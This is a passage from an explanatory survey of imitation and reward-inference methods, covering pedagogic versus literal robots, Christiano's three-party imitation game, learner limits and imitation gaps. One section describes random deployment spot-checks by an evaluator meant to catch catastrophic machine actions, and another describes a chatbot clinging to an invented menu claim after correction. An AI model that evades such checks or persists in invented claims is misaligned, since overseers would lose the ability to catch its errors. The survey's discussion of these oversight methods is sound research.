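The product is the same as in ordinary Bayesian reward inference. The gap is the difference between how informative *D* is under *R* and how informative the best lesson of the same length would be. λ is the learner's confidence that someone is teaching it, and at λ = 0 the learner becomes an ordinary Bayesian one. In a simulated task of learning which balls belong in which bins, it needed fewer demonstrations than the ordinary learner. However, the lessons came from the same teaching algorithm that the learner used to calculate the gap, so it had a perfect model of its teacher.

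Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, allow for a less perfect human. They start from the assistance game, but their human makes Boltzmann errors. At each step, she sees the robot's action *a*_R and then chooses her own action *a*_H with a probability proportional to

exp(β · Q(*s*, *b*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ)).

Here *b* is the robot's belief about what she wants, and β is the inverse of her temperature, so a higher β means fewer errors. Q is the total reward the pair can expect if she wants θ, including the reward from what the robot does after learning from her action. The robot then updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

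The value of an action to her depends on what the robot will infer from it, and what the robot should infer depends on how valuable the action would be to her under each θ. When her choices and the robot's updates are consistent with each other, Fisac and colleagues call the solution a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. The planner finds one by working backwards from the end of the task.

In their example, a human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers from this that she wants soup, much as waiting signalled a sandwich in Malik and colleagues' game. A literal robot sees the same actions but keeps its wrong belief.

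With four recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), the pair made the right dish 97% of the time in equilibrium, and 46% of the time when the human ignored the robot's beliefs and the robot expected this. With a very erratic human (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%, so interpreting her actions more cleverly helped little.

As in the lava example, more than one code may work, and Fisac and colleagues' method doesn't explain how people would settle on one. Their success rates also compare two pairs in which the robot is right about whether the human is teaching, so they don't measure what happens if the robot expects a teacher and the human is just cooking.

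### What if the robot is wrong about the human?

Suppose the woman was crossing the park on her way to work, with no thought of the robot. If the grass is allowed, there is a 50% chance that she takes the pavement anyway. If she does, the pedagogic robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, and no later observation can change this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. A literal robot makes a milder error if she is teaching. It gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed, when that probability should be zero.

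Milli and Dragan prove a general result about such errors. Write U(H, R) for the reward that a human H and a robot R earn together. H₀ is a literal human and R₀ is the robot's best response to her. H₁ is a human who does at least as well with R₀ as the literal human does, and R₁ is the robot's best response to H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

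1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with her.
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, by definition.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with her.

In any task where the human and the robot receive the same reward, a literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a human who isn't teaching. This also holds at deeper levels, for instance when the human teaches a robot that already expects to be taught.

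To put numbers on the park example, suppose the robot later has to cross the park itself. A shortcut over the grass is worth 6 if the grass is allowed and −6 if it is forbidden, and the pavement is worth 0. For a cost of 1, the robot can first read a sign that states the rule. If it saw the woman on the grass, it takes the shortcut. If it saw her on the pavement, a literal robot reads the sign, since a one-in-three chance of gaining 6 is worth more than 1. A pedagogic robot sees no reason to read it and takes the pavement. On average, they earn:

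| | She is teaching | She is not teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 3 | 1.5 |
| Literal robot | 2.5 | 2.25 |

The four results are in the order the theorem requires. In this case, the literal robot is the better choice unless more than 60% of walkers are teaching.

But the theorem only ranks the rewards, and a designer also needs to know how much reward each wrong assumption would lose. Suppose reading the sign lowers the reward by 1.9 instead of 1. The literal robot then earns 2.05 with a teacher and about 1.58 with someone who is not teaching, while the pedagogic robot still earns 3 with a teacher and 1.5 otherwise. The rewards rank in the same order as before, but the pedagogic robot is now the better choice once about 7% of walkers are teaching. The theorem does establish that the literal robot has the better worst case, but which robot does better on average depends on the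 task and on how many people teach.

The proof also assumes that each robot responds perfectly to the human it expects, which requires an exact model of her. It further assumes that a human who tries to teach a literal robot does no worse than one who doesn't try. Ho and colleagues' finding that a standard algorithm learned more from teachers supports the second assumption, at least for their grid. That assumption could fail if a teacher badly misjudges what the robot will infer.

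### The test on human data

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on data from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. Each robot used a participant's recorded actions to infer which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better with the people who were teaching. The difference was not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that the pedagogic robot gained no measurable benefit from assuming that people were teaching. With simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, as expected. Its policy was the best response to that model, but the participants did not behave like the model, so the first inequality failed for real people.

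One reason may be that some participants in the teaching group taught only part of the time, or not at all. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

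This explains only part of the result, since at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have outperformed the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified, and these departures hurt the pedagogic robot more. Milli and Dragan consider robustness to such unknown departures the main reason to prefer a literal robot.

Telling the pedagogic robot who was teaching would not have been enough, because it gained nothing even in the group whose members all had instructions and a financial incentive to teach. It could not predict how they would teach. Human observers in the 2018 experiment did learn more when they assumed a demonstration was meant to teach them, which suggests that people's expectations of a teacher are more accurate than the formal model, or less rigid.

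The evidence against pedagogic robots is still limited to one experiment with about 60 people, on a small grid with three colours. Literal robots may also do less well in tasks where the human cannot make herself understood to them, as in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example with the toy blocks.

### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a model in which the human follows the teaching policy at some steps and the literal policy at others. This model predicted the teachers' actions far better than either policy alone, even with a mixture of 99% to 1%. But a robot that used it guessed the reward no more accurately than before.

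They explain this with a counterexample, which can be adapted to a kitchen. Suppose a robot has recordings of nine people, three who wanted tea and six who wanted coffee. Two of the tea drinkers reached for the tea tin first and one for the kettle. Four of the coffee drinkers reached for the coffee tin first and two for the kettle. In Model 1, everyone reaches for their own tin with probability 2/3 and for the kettle with probability 1/3, which matches the recordings exactly. Model 2 is the same for tea drinkers, but in it coffee drinkers reach for the kettle with probability 2/3. Model 1 is the better predictor because it makes the recorded actions four times as probable.

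Now the robot has to infer from the same actions what each person wanted, starting with a prior of one half for each drink. If someone reaches for a tin, both models give the right answer with certainty. If someone reaches for the kettle, Model 1 gives coffee a probability of 1/2 and Model 2 gives it 2/3. Two of the three people who reached for the kettle wanted coffee, so Model 2 gives the nine true wishes a joint probability of 14.8%, compared with 12.5% for Model 1.

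The prior is partly at fault in this example, because coffee drinkers were twice as common as tea drinkers. Model 2's mistake happens to make up for that. With a prior of 2/3 for coffee, Model 1 would do better at inference too, at 14.8% against 12.8%. An exact model of people combined with an accurate prior gives the right posterior. But no model of human teaching is exact, and an inexact one may predict people well in ways unrelated to the reward but misjudge the few actions that reveal it.

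Milli and Dragan mention that designers could instead choose the model that infers rewards best. This is harder to compute, because the probability of the true reward depends on what the model predicts under all the other rewards as well. It also requires recordings of people whose true rewards the designer already knows.

### Does it help to reason further?

Teacher and learner can keep adjusting to each other. In the park, with α = 1, a robot that expects a literal walker gives the grass a probability of 1/3 after seeing her on the pavement. A robot that expects the walker to be teaching the first robot gives the grass 1/5. Another round of adjustment lowers the probability to 1/7, and it keeps falling towards 0 with further rounds.

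Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, study what happens when both sides carry this process to the end. The teacher and learner each start from a table of how well each demonstration fits each hypothesis. Wang and colleagues prove that if the two tables differ slightly, the final policies also differ only slightly. In simulations where they altered 3% of the entries in one party's table, pairs that had carried the process to the end still communicated better than pairs that had stopped after one step. This suggests that some of the fragility of pedagogic robots comes from stopping too soon.

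Teachers who choose demonstrations too strictly lose this advantage. In the simulations, the same differences between the tables did more damage when both sides strongly favoured the single best demonstration (a high α). If teacher and learner disagree about which demonstration is best for a hypothesis, they can misunderstand each other completely. A designer who wants a robot to expect teaching therefore has reason to assume that the teacher will often give a less than perfect demonstration.

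But these results concern two parties who are both trying to communicate, and a woman on her way to work isn't trying to tell the robot anything. In her case, further rounds make the error worse by bringing the robot closer to certainty that the grass is forbidden. A learner could instead be uncertain whether anyone is teaching it, a possibility Ho and colleagues raise in *Communication in Action*. If half of all walkers are perfect teachers and half are literal, the probability that the grass is allowed should fall to 1/5 when the robot sees someone on the pavement. The robot would then still read the sign if it were the one that takes less effort to read. But the robot has to estimate the proportion of teachers roughly correctly, and Milli and Dragan's mixture model did not improve its guesses about real people.

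### Helping people to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on helping people teach instead. A simple, literal robot may be easier to teach because people can better predict what it will conclude.

Cakmak and Lopes had already tried something similar. Besides the 40 people who received no advice, they asked another 40 to teach the same four tasks after reading a short explanation of what makes a demonstration informative. They advised this group to let the robot see every type of terrain and to start where several routes are almost equally good. Seventeen people in this group found an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with five in the group without advice. The learner's remaining uncertainty was lower on average with the advice in all four tasks, although the difference was statistically significant in only one. The advice helped most in the harder tasks, but even there the learner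 was left far more uncertain on average than it would have been with demonstrations chosen by the algorithm.

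## What can an expert do when the learner cannot copy it exactly?

Even a well-chosen demonstration is of little use to a learner that cannot carry it out. Christiano's *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, describes a human who wants to train a robot to stack blocks. She stacks them in about three seconds in 95% of her trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can reproduce her failed trials almost exactly.

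### Why the closest imitation can be failure

Christiano considers three natural measures of how well the robot imitates the human: the probability that they do the same thing, the KL divergence (which measures how far one probability distribution is from another), and how hard it is to tell them apart. He argues that all three favour a robot that fails every time.

To check this, suppose that every run is a fast stack, a slow stack or a collapse. An evaluator sees one run, which is equally likely to be the expert's or the learner's, and guesses whose it is.

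| Share of the robot's runs that collapse | 100% | 5% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it does the same as the human | 5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| KL divergence of the robot from the human | 3.0 | infinite | infinite |
| Accuracy of the best possible evaluator | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Runs in which the robot stacks the blocks | 0% | 95% | 100% |

The divergence is infinite if the robot ever succeeds, because the human's policy gives slow stacking a probability of zero. On the third measure, always failing and failing 5% of the time are equally good if the evaluator only has to guess. If the evaluator must also state its confidence and is scored by logarithmic loss, the robot that always fails is the hardest to tell apart from the human.

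She wants slow, successful stacking but never demonstrates it. More recordings would not help. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call this misspecification error, the loss that remains because no policy available to the learner matches the expert's. They point out that it can arise even when a person demonstrates by remotely controlling a robot of the same model as the learner, because wear and manufacturing faults make individual robots differ.

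Copying agents appealed to Christiano because a copying agent would never do anything its user wouldn't do. He concludes from the blocks example that an inexact copy has no such guarantee. The obvious alternative is to have the robot maximise something, such as an inferred reward or a rater's score for its actions. He calls this sensible, but he wanted to avoid some of the risks of maximisation, so he looked for a way to fix imitation.

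### A game of three parties

His proposal in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* is that the human should change how she does the task. He describes it as a game:

- The human always accomplishes the task. Within that limit, she tries to make the evaluator take her for the machine.
- The machine tries to make the evaluator take it for the human. It has no other goal and doesn't need to know what the task is.
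- The evaluator, a second AI system, tries to tell which of them produced each result.

In the block-stacking example, the evaluator first learns that three-second runs come from the human. The robot can't speed up to match the human, so she slows down to ten seconds. A collapsed pile now identifies the robot, because the developer has to discard any run in which the human's pile collapses. The robot can then pass for human only by stacking the blocks slowly.

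In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano compares this with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Their classifier corresponds to the evaluator and their learner to the machine, but their expert never adapts. In his example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. The evaluator may learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A machine that trains to satisfy this rule keeps trying to collect stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could match the human's score by other means. In Christiano's version, the human notices the rule and stops collecting stars, while still scoring as many points as she can. The evaluator then has to find another difference, and the process repeats.

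If the evaluator learns to catch only the latest strategy, the human and the learner could keep cycling back to old ones. Christiano therefore suggests training the evaluator on all the strategies they have used so far. The evaluator can also commit to a classifier before the human acts, so that she has one fixed rule to study.

None of the three gets a reward for effects on the outside world, and the human alone decides how to achieve the task. Christiano thinks this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. If the evaluator can recognise a catastrophic action, it will attribute it to the machine, since the human would hardly ever take it.

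Playing the game for every decision would take too much of the human's time, so in deployment most of the machine's actions go ahead unchecked. Occasionally the system pauses and the human works out an action without seeing the machine's. The evaluator gets both and guesses which is which. The machine loses a point if the guess is right and gains one if it is wrong, so it should choose every action as if this check were about to happen.

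### The intersection of abilities

Christiano argues that this game can teach the machine whatever lies in the "intersection" of its abilities and the human's. The argument starts from a case where training has failed and none of the three can improve any further:

1. The machine does not achieve the task, while the human always does.
2. The evaluator can recognise success, so it can tell them apart.
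3. Its classifier divides all the ways of achieving the task into "human" ways and "machine" ways.
4. The machine can't find any of the human ways, or it would use one to fool the evaluator. She can't find any of the machine ways, or she would use one too.

By definition, the intersection can achieve a task if the evaluator cannot learn any division that leaves both the expert and the machine stuck in this way. So if training fails, the task lies outside the intersection. The game also can't be relied on for such tasks, because it gives the machine no incentive to succeed in a way that the evaluator recognises as a machine's.

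The set of actions that the human and the machine share can be smaller than either one's own set. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, each can cross a room, but they have no way of moving in common.

The intersection also depends on what the evaluator sees. If the evaluator sees only who has reached the other side of the room, it can't distinguish walking from crawling, so crossing the room is in the intersection. Similarly, the human would not have to slow down if the evaluator saw only the finished pile. But an evaluator that can't see the process also can't object to a robot that breaks a vase on its way to the blocks.

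### What the argument requires

The task needs no formal definition, but the evaluator has to recognise success. Christiano gives the example of writing an explanatory document of a given quality. If the evaluator can't detect factual errors, a machine can match the human's style, get the facts wrong and still pass. The evaluator can also be too strong for training to work. He cites experience with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The networks learn well only if they stay roughly equal in ability.

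The human has to understand how the evaluator distinguishes her behaviour from the learner's. If the evaluator is a linear classifier, she may be able to read this off the weights. For more complicated evaluators, Christiano suggests giving her detailed feedback so that she can learn by trial and error, using a model that people can inspect, or having the evaluator explain its judgements. He admits in Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* that it is hard to tell how difficult this would be without trying it.

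Even if both conditions hold, there may be no way of doing the task that both the human and the machine can manage.

### Imitating a human who has AI assistants

Christiano proposes using AI assistants to widen the range of behavior the human can demonstrate. In the video game, she could tell an assistant to "move to point X" and let it steer, which might produce paths that look less human. An assistant could also search for a path close to hers that fools the evaluator. For a robot that can't match her hands, she could demonstrate the task by directing another AI system's basic movements. The learner then imitates the human and her assistant together.

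He hopes the same method can let imitation exceed human ability. To demonstrate chess beyond her own level, the expert might want assistants that evaluate moves and point out what matters in a position. She and her current assistants would then have to demonstrate those tasks too, so that the next assistants could learn them.

One objection is that errors may accumulate, because each new assistant is an imperfect copy of a human who relied on imperfect copies. If each generation preserves 95% of the skill of the one before, about 60% is left after ten generations. If the human corrects four fifths of the errors each time, the loss per generation falls to 1% and about 90% is left. But she can correct only the errors she notices, and the assistants are most useful on tasks that she can't easily check.

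This calculation leaves out any new skill that the human and her assistants gain by working together, so it doesn't show that the method must fail. Christiano says he is less certain of the method when it is combined with meeting halfway than when the machine is trained on human approval. He adds that in some domains it would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning with an unnecessary and expensive human in the loop.

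### People who adapt to a robot's limits

Robotics engineers have built systems that tell people, while they demonstrate, what the robot can't do. A model of the robot takes the place of the evaluator. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, asked 15 people to demonstrate two tasks with a hand-held gripper. One model predicted the command that would take the robot from each recorded position to the next, and another predicted where that command would really take it. The further this predicted position was from the recorded one, the less feasible the movement.

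Everyone first demonstrated without feedback. Five people then saw their movements on a screen, coloured by feasibility, five felt the handle vibrate when a movement was infeasible, and five got both. A robot learned a separate policy from each set of demonstrations, with these success rates:

| | No feedback | Screen | Vibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a peg past an obstacle | 0% | 78% | 66% | 90% |
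| Tracing a circle | 26.7% | 60% | 80% | 88% |

The learners in the feedback groups also ignored the least feasible parts of the recordings. But for the people who had both kinds of feedback, switching this filter off left the success rate at 88% in both tasks, so the gain must come mainly from the demonstrations. Practice may explain some of the gain, since people always gave the demonstrations without feedback first.

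Vibration alone produced the most feasible movements in the peg task, but they varied more between demonstrations, and the robot learned less from them than from the other two feedback groups' movements. Adapted demonstrations therefore have to be consistent as well as feasible. The feedback also shows people only which parts of a movement are infeasible. They have to work out what to do instead, which Takahashi and colleagues warn could take beginners a lot of trial and error.

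Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FeasibleCap*, mounted an iPhone on a hand-held gripper. Its screen shows a virtual robot arm that turns red when the real arm couldn't reach a position, move fast enough or avoid hitting itself. For each task, a robot then replayed ten demonstrations recorded with this guidance and ten recorded without it. Guidance raised the number of successful replays from eight to ten in a pick-and-place task, and from two to six in one that required tossing a block into a bin.

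The four remaining failures in the tossing task occurred because people throwing the block flick their wrist faster than the robot's joints can turn. They do this even when they pay full attention, and the flick is over before they can react to the warning. Yin and colleagues suggest correcting the robot's movement during deployment instead. They didn't train a policy on the demonstrations, so the experiment shows only that the robot could repeat more of them.

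A demonstration adapted to one robot can still be useful for others. The real arm successfully replayed seven out of ten demonstrations when the virtual arm was a different model, compared with eight when the models matched.

### Machine experts that adapt to the learner

If the expert is a machine, its developer can train it to allow for the learner's limits. In simulations by Tschiatschek and colleagues, a learner that avoided markers near the most valuable objects earned an average reward of 7.20 when the expert allowed for this, and 0.01 when it didn't. An unrestricted learner earned about 8. For a learner that had to avoid almost every valuable object, adapting the expert raised the reward only from 0 to 1.30.

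Without feedback, an expert that doesn't know the learner's limits generally can't do better than ignore them. Experts that adjusted each lesson after watching the learner did nearly as well as one that knew the limits from the start, and much better than one that cautiously assumed every possible limit.

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, start from a known bound, in which the learner's shortfall grows with the average divergence between its actions and the expert's. Developers usually reduce this divergence by training the learner. Messikommer and colleagues also change the expert, by training it to maximise

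*r*(*s*, *a*) − KL(π_E(· | *s*) ‖ π_L(· | *s*)),

where *r* is the ordinary reward and π_E and π_L are the expert's and the learner's policies. The expert thus loses reward whenever it enters a state where the learner would act differently.

In one test, the shortest route led through a maze with lava, which the learner couldn't tell from safe ground. The adapted expert walked around the maze, and the learner followed it to the goal in every test run. In another test, a robot arm had to open a drawer using a camera that the arm could block. Learners succeeded 88% of the time with an adapted expert and 61% with an otherwise identical expert that didn't adapt. The adapted expert also earned more reward, so an expert can sometimes make its behavior easier to copy without performing worse.

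A similar problem arises when a small language model learns from the reasoning of a much larger one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small models learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's elaborate reasoning. It recommends choosing the teacher to suit the student. But *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found the effect only in some tasks and settings, so a weaker teacher is not a safe default.

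*TeacherGRPO* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the strong teacher instead of replacing it. The researchers first tried training the teacher to imitate the student. On questions about dates, students of the adapted teacher at first improved from 30.2% to 38.5%. With more training, the teacher picked up the student's errors and its own accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.8%. Its students then scored 29.0%, less than students of the original teacher. Christiano's rule that the human must always accomplish the task guards against this decline in the teacher's own accuracy.

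The final method rewards the teacher for correct answers and for resembling the student where the two differ most. It also penalises long-winded routine steps. Across four reasoning tests, students of this teacher averaged 45.5%, compared with 39.2% for students of the original teacher. The teacher's own average rose slightly, from 67.9% to 69.4%. With a pair of smaller models, the students gained only three percentage points.

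Sometimes nobody can change what the expert does, for instance because the recordings already exist. The learner then has to find out by practice which of its unavoidable errors seriously hurt its performance. Some efficient methods start this practice from states in the expert's recordings, but a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from halfway may be unable to get halfway. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it helps to start from a wider range of states, including those that a good policy within the learner's abilities would reach. Recordings of less skilled robots can supply such states. In the paper's simulated control and walking tasks, these recordings improved learning when they covered the states that the learner's best available policy would visit.

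## What if the expert knows things that the learner does not?

A robot may be able to perform every action the expert takes and still fail because it lacks the information the expert uses to choose between them. Researchers call the resulting loss in performance the imitation gap. Developers often create this gap themselves by choosing an expert with information the robot will lack. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, note that it is convenient to compute shortest routes from a complete map and train a robot to follow them, even though the robot will later have only a camera.

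### A prize in one of two boxes

Suppose that one of two boxes holds a prize worth 1 to the woman, the other is empty, and the robot will later have to open a box for her. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. Looking into the boxes first reduces the payoff by 0.1. The woman knows where the prize is, so she opens the right box at once and gets 1. In the recordings, she opens each box half the time and never looks first. A robot that copies her picks a box at random and gets 0.5 on average. If it looked first, it would get 0.9.

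More recordings would show the same even split. DAgger doesn't help either. When the robot stands in front of the boxes, the woman labels the situation with the box she would choose. She chooses the one with the prize, which is the left one half the time. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses the same payoffs for a problem called TigerDoor, where a tiger waits behind one of two doors and the learner can listen for it first.

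If the woman foresees that the robot will copy her, she should look before opening a box, even though she doesn't need to. Looking lowers her reward by 0.1, but the robot gains 0.4 each time it looks instead of guessing. If one demonstration is enough, the robot's first use of it more than makes up for her loss. However, a copying robot also reproduces how often she looks. If she looks in a share *p* of the recordings, its average reward is 0.5 + 0.4*p*, so looking in one recording out of ten raises the average only to 0.54. Looking in all of a hundred recordings lowers her total reward by 10, which the robot makes up for in 25 uses.

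But a robot that infers rewards may misread her, as with the cupboard. Suppose it knows that she knew where the prize was, and considers it equally likely that looking gives her a reward of −0.1 or, because she enjoys it, 0.1. If it assumes a Boltzmann expert with a temperature of 0.1 who ignores the robot, the odds shift as they did with the two cafés. After one demonstration it is 73% sure that she enjoys looking, and after three it is 95% sure. It will then look into the boxes even when it already knows where the prize is.

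A robot that isn't sure what the expert knew may instead conclude that she didn't know where the prize was. This does no harm at the boxes, since someone who doesn't know where the prize is should look, but the robot may later ignore her when she points to the right box. A robot that expects to be taught can avoid both mistakes, as long as the expert really is teaching.

### Copying averages over what the learner cannot see

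Weihs and colleagues prove that this guessing is what perfect imitation leads to. Let *o* be what the learner observes and *s* the full state, which the expert sees. If the learner can represent every policy that depends only on *o*, the policy that imitates best is

π_L(*a* | *o*) = E[π_E(*a* | *s*) | *o*].

The average is over all the states that look like *o* to the learner, weighted by how often they occur in training. In the boxes example, it is the average of "always left" and "always right".

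Such an average can be worse than doing nothing. In an example that Weihs and colleagues call Poisoned Doors, the first door hides a reward of 1 and opens only with a fixed code. One of the other doors, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, and the rest give a reward of −2. The expert knows which door hides the 2 and opens it. With four doors, a copying learner picks one of the three unlocked doors at random and earns (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, on average. It should learn the code instead, but the expert never enters it.

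In the experiment, pure imitation earned −0.59. Reinforcement learning alone earned 0, the score for avoiding the unlocked doors but never finding the code. Combinations of the two earned −0.17. A learner that starts by imitating has to unlearn the habit of opening the unlocked doors and then find the code by chance.

Missing information can also waste time. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor that extends ten steps each way, with its goal at one end, and can see one step ahead. An expert who knows where the goal is takes ten steps. Without that knowledge, the best policy is to walk towards one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. A robot that copies the expert goes left or right at random until it sees an end, and takes 91 steps on average. Weihs and colleagues, who devised this task, trained learners on a two-dimensional version. The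 learners did almost as well as possible when the expert saw as far as they did, and much worse when it saw even slightly farther.

The gap can arise even when the learner has no way to find out which door is right. Li and colleagues describe a second version of their problem in which the learner cannot listen, and the prize is worth 2 on the left and 1 on the right. The copier still picks at random and earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door would earn 1. The recordings show how often each door was right but not how much the prize was worth, so no copier can learn from them that always opening the left door is better.

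### When can the learner match the expert anyway?

Some of the expert's private knowledge is harmless. *RAIL* (2026) gives a simple sufficient condition: given what the learner observes, the expert's action does not depend on anything else she sees. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a weaker condition and proves that it is necessary and sufficient for a single decision.

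In their example, a car learns to drive on a motorway from drone footage. The human driver watches the tail light of the car in front, but the drone doesn't record that light. A causal diagram has four variables: the cars' positions and speeds Z, the tail light L, the driver's acceleration X and the reward Y. An arrow means that one variable directly influences another. Arrows run from Z to L, from Z and L to X, and from Z, L and X to Y. The learner sees Z and X but not L or Y.

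To check whether imitation is possible, take the diagram and proceed as follows:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the action X, so that only other links between X and Y remain.
2. Look for a set of variables that the learner can observe before acting and that blocks all these remaining links.
3. If there is one, copy how often the expert takes each action given those variables. The learner then earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the reward function is.

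No such set exists in the motorway example, because the tail light influences both the driver's action and the reward, and the learner can't see it. Zhang and colleagues give numbers for which the driver always succeeds and a learner that copies the driver succeeds half the time. If the light influenced the driver's action but not the reward, the learner could copy how the driver accelerates at each position and speed and do equally well. In the box example, the prize's location plays the same role as the tail light, so the robot can't match the woman.

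The condition concerns only whether the learner can match the expert exactly. For the boxes, the answer is "no" whether the robot can earn 0.9 by looking or has to guess. The condition also requires a correct diagram. Zhang and colleagues show that imitation is sometimes possible even when the diagram alone would rule it out, if the recorded frequencies happen to be favourable.

A learner may also be able to use other observations in place of what it can't observe. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give the example of a driver who reacts to car horns. A self-driving car without a microphone can still imitate this driver perfectly if its cameras show the traffic that makes other drivers honk. In their example, the car succeeds every time with cameras at the front, back and sides, but only half the time without the side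 cameras.

When a task involves several actions in a row, a standard check of this kind can wrongly indicate that imitation will work. In one example, the expert's first action depends on a hidden coin flip, and the right second action depends on the first. Imitation passes the check, but the learner fails half the time. Kumor and colleagues therefore start with the last action and work backwards, assuming at each step that the learner, not the expert, will take all the later ones. This can also show that a later action makes up for an earlier one the learner couldn't match. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) extends the approach to learners that know something about the form of the reward function and can use that knowledge to outperform the expert.

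The learner may also find out what the expert knows as the task goes on. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) proves a bound on the imitation gap in which one term disappears if the learner's history contains everything the expert saw.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A model that predicts sequences can make a further mistake after it guesses. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) also uses two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who always knew where the prize was, so every box she opened contained it. When she opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize. If the model has to choose, it gives each box a probability of one half and picks one at random, say box 1. It then predicts the result as if the expert had made the choice, so it predicts with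 certainty that the prize is in box 1.

Let θ stand for the location of the prize, *a* for the action and *r* for the result. The model updates its belief as if the expert had acted:

P(θ | *a*, *r*) ∝ P(θ) · P(*a* | θ) · P(*r* | θ, *a*).

The factor P(*a* | θ) is the probability that the expert would open this box if the prize were at θ. It is evidence when she acts, because she knows θ, but the model chose without knowing it. For the model's own actions, the correct update leaves that factor out:

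P(θ | do(*a*), *r*) ∝ P(θ) · P(*r* | θ, *a*).

The "do" marks an action set from outside, which statisticians call an intervention. The model then gets information about the prize only from what is inside the box, not from the act of opening it.

Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that makes the same error. It invents the claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu, treats that claim as evidence, and keeps returning to it even after the customer corrects the mistake. The error doesn't arise if the model can observe everything the expert based her choice on, because the model's own action then adds no information about the past.

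The corrected model draws a possible location of the prize from its current belief, does what the expert would do if the prize were there, and learns from the result. If it finds the frog in box 1 and faces the same boxes again, it opens box 2. Ortega and colleagues note that such a learner converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions. The corrected model no longer treats its own actions as evidence of where the prize is, but it still earns only 0.5 on average on its first attempt. The expert would never look before opening a box, wherever the prize was, so the model doesn't either.

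### Using rewards during training

If the learner receives rewards during training, it can discover for itself that looking pays. The question is then when to trust the expert. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, trains an extra part of the network purely to imitate her. Where this part can reproduce her actions, the learner imitates. Where it can't, the learner relies on rewards. The weight on imitation in a state is

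*w* = exp(−α · *d*),

where *d* is the KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and those of the imitating part, and α sets how quickly trust declines. In front of the closed boxes, *d* is log 2, or 0.69, so with α = 10 the weight on imitation is about 0.001. Once the robot can see the prize, *d* can fall to zero and it can simply copy her.

ADVISOR learned the code in Poisoned Doors and earned the full reward of 1. When a robot in a simulated home had to reach given coordinates, ADVISOR succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 77% for imitation and 79% for reinforcement learning. When the robot had to search for an object, ADVISOR learned faster, but by the end of training reinforcement learning alone succeeded slightly more often, at 32% against 30%.

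Li and colleagues object that such methods waste the expert's knowledge wherever the learner can't copy her. They instead train a machine expert together with the learner. In each round, the expert starts from the learner's policy and improves it using rewards and the full state, and the learner then copies the result. In the version with prizes of 2 and 1, both start by choosing each door half the time. The expert shifts towards whichever door is correct, but it shifts further when that is the left door, because the left prize is worth more. The learner averages over the two cases, so it shifts towards the left door and, after enough rounds, always opens it. They prove that under an idealised update rule the learner improves just as it would with ordinary reinforcement learning, while the better-informed expert does the noisier part of the learning.

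Sometimes none of this is necessary, because the learner can nearly work out the state from what it has seen. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, show that the reward lost by copying is at most twice the sum, over all steps, of the probability that the learner's best guess about the state is wrong. If that probability is 1% at each of ten steps and the highest possible total reward is 1, a learner can come within 0.2 of the expert. In simulated walking tasks, copying became less competitive with reinforcement learning as motor noise increased. An expert trained with extra noise was sometimes better to copy than one trained for the real conditions. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that copying cannot encourage actions whose only purpose is to gather information.

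### A prior for the cost of looking

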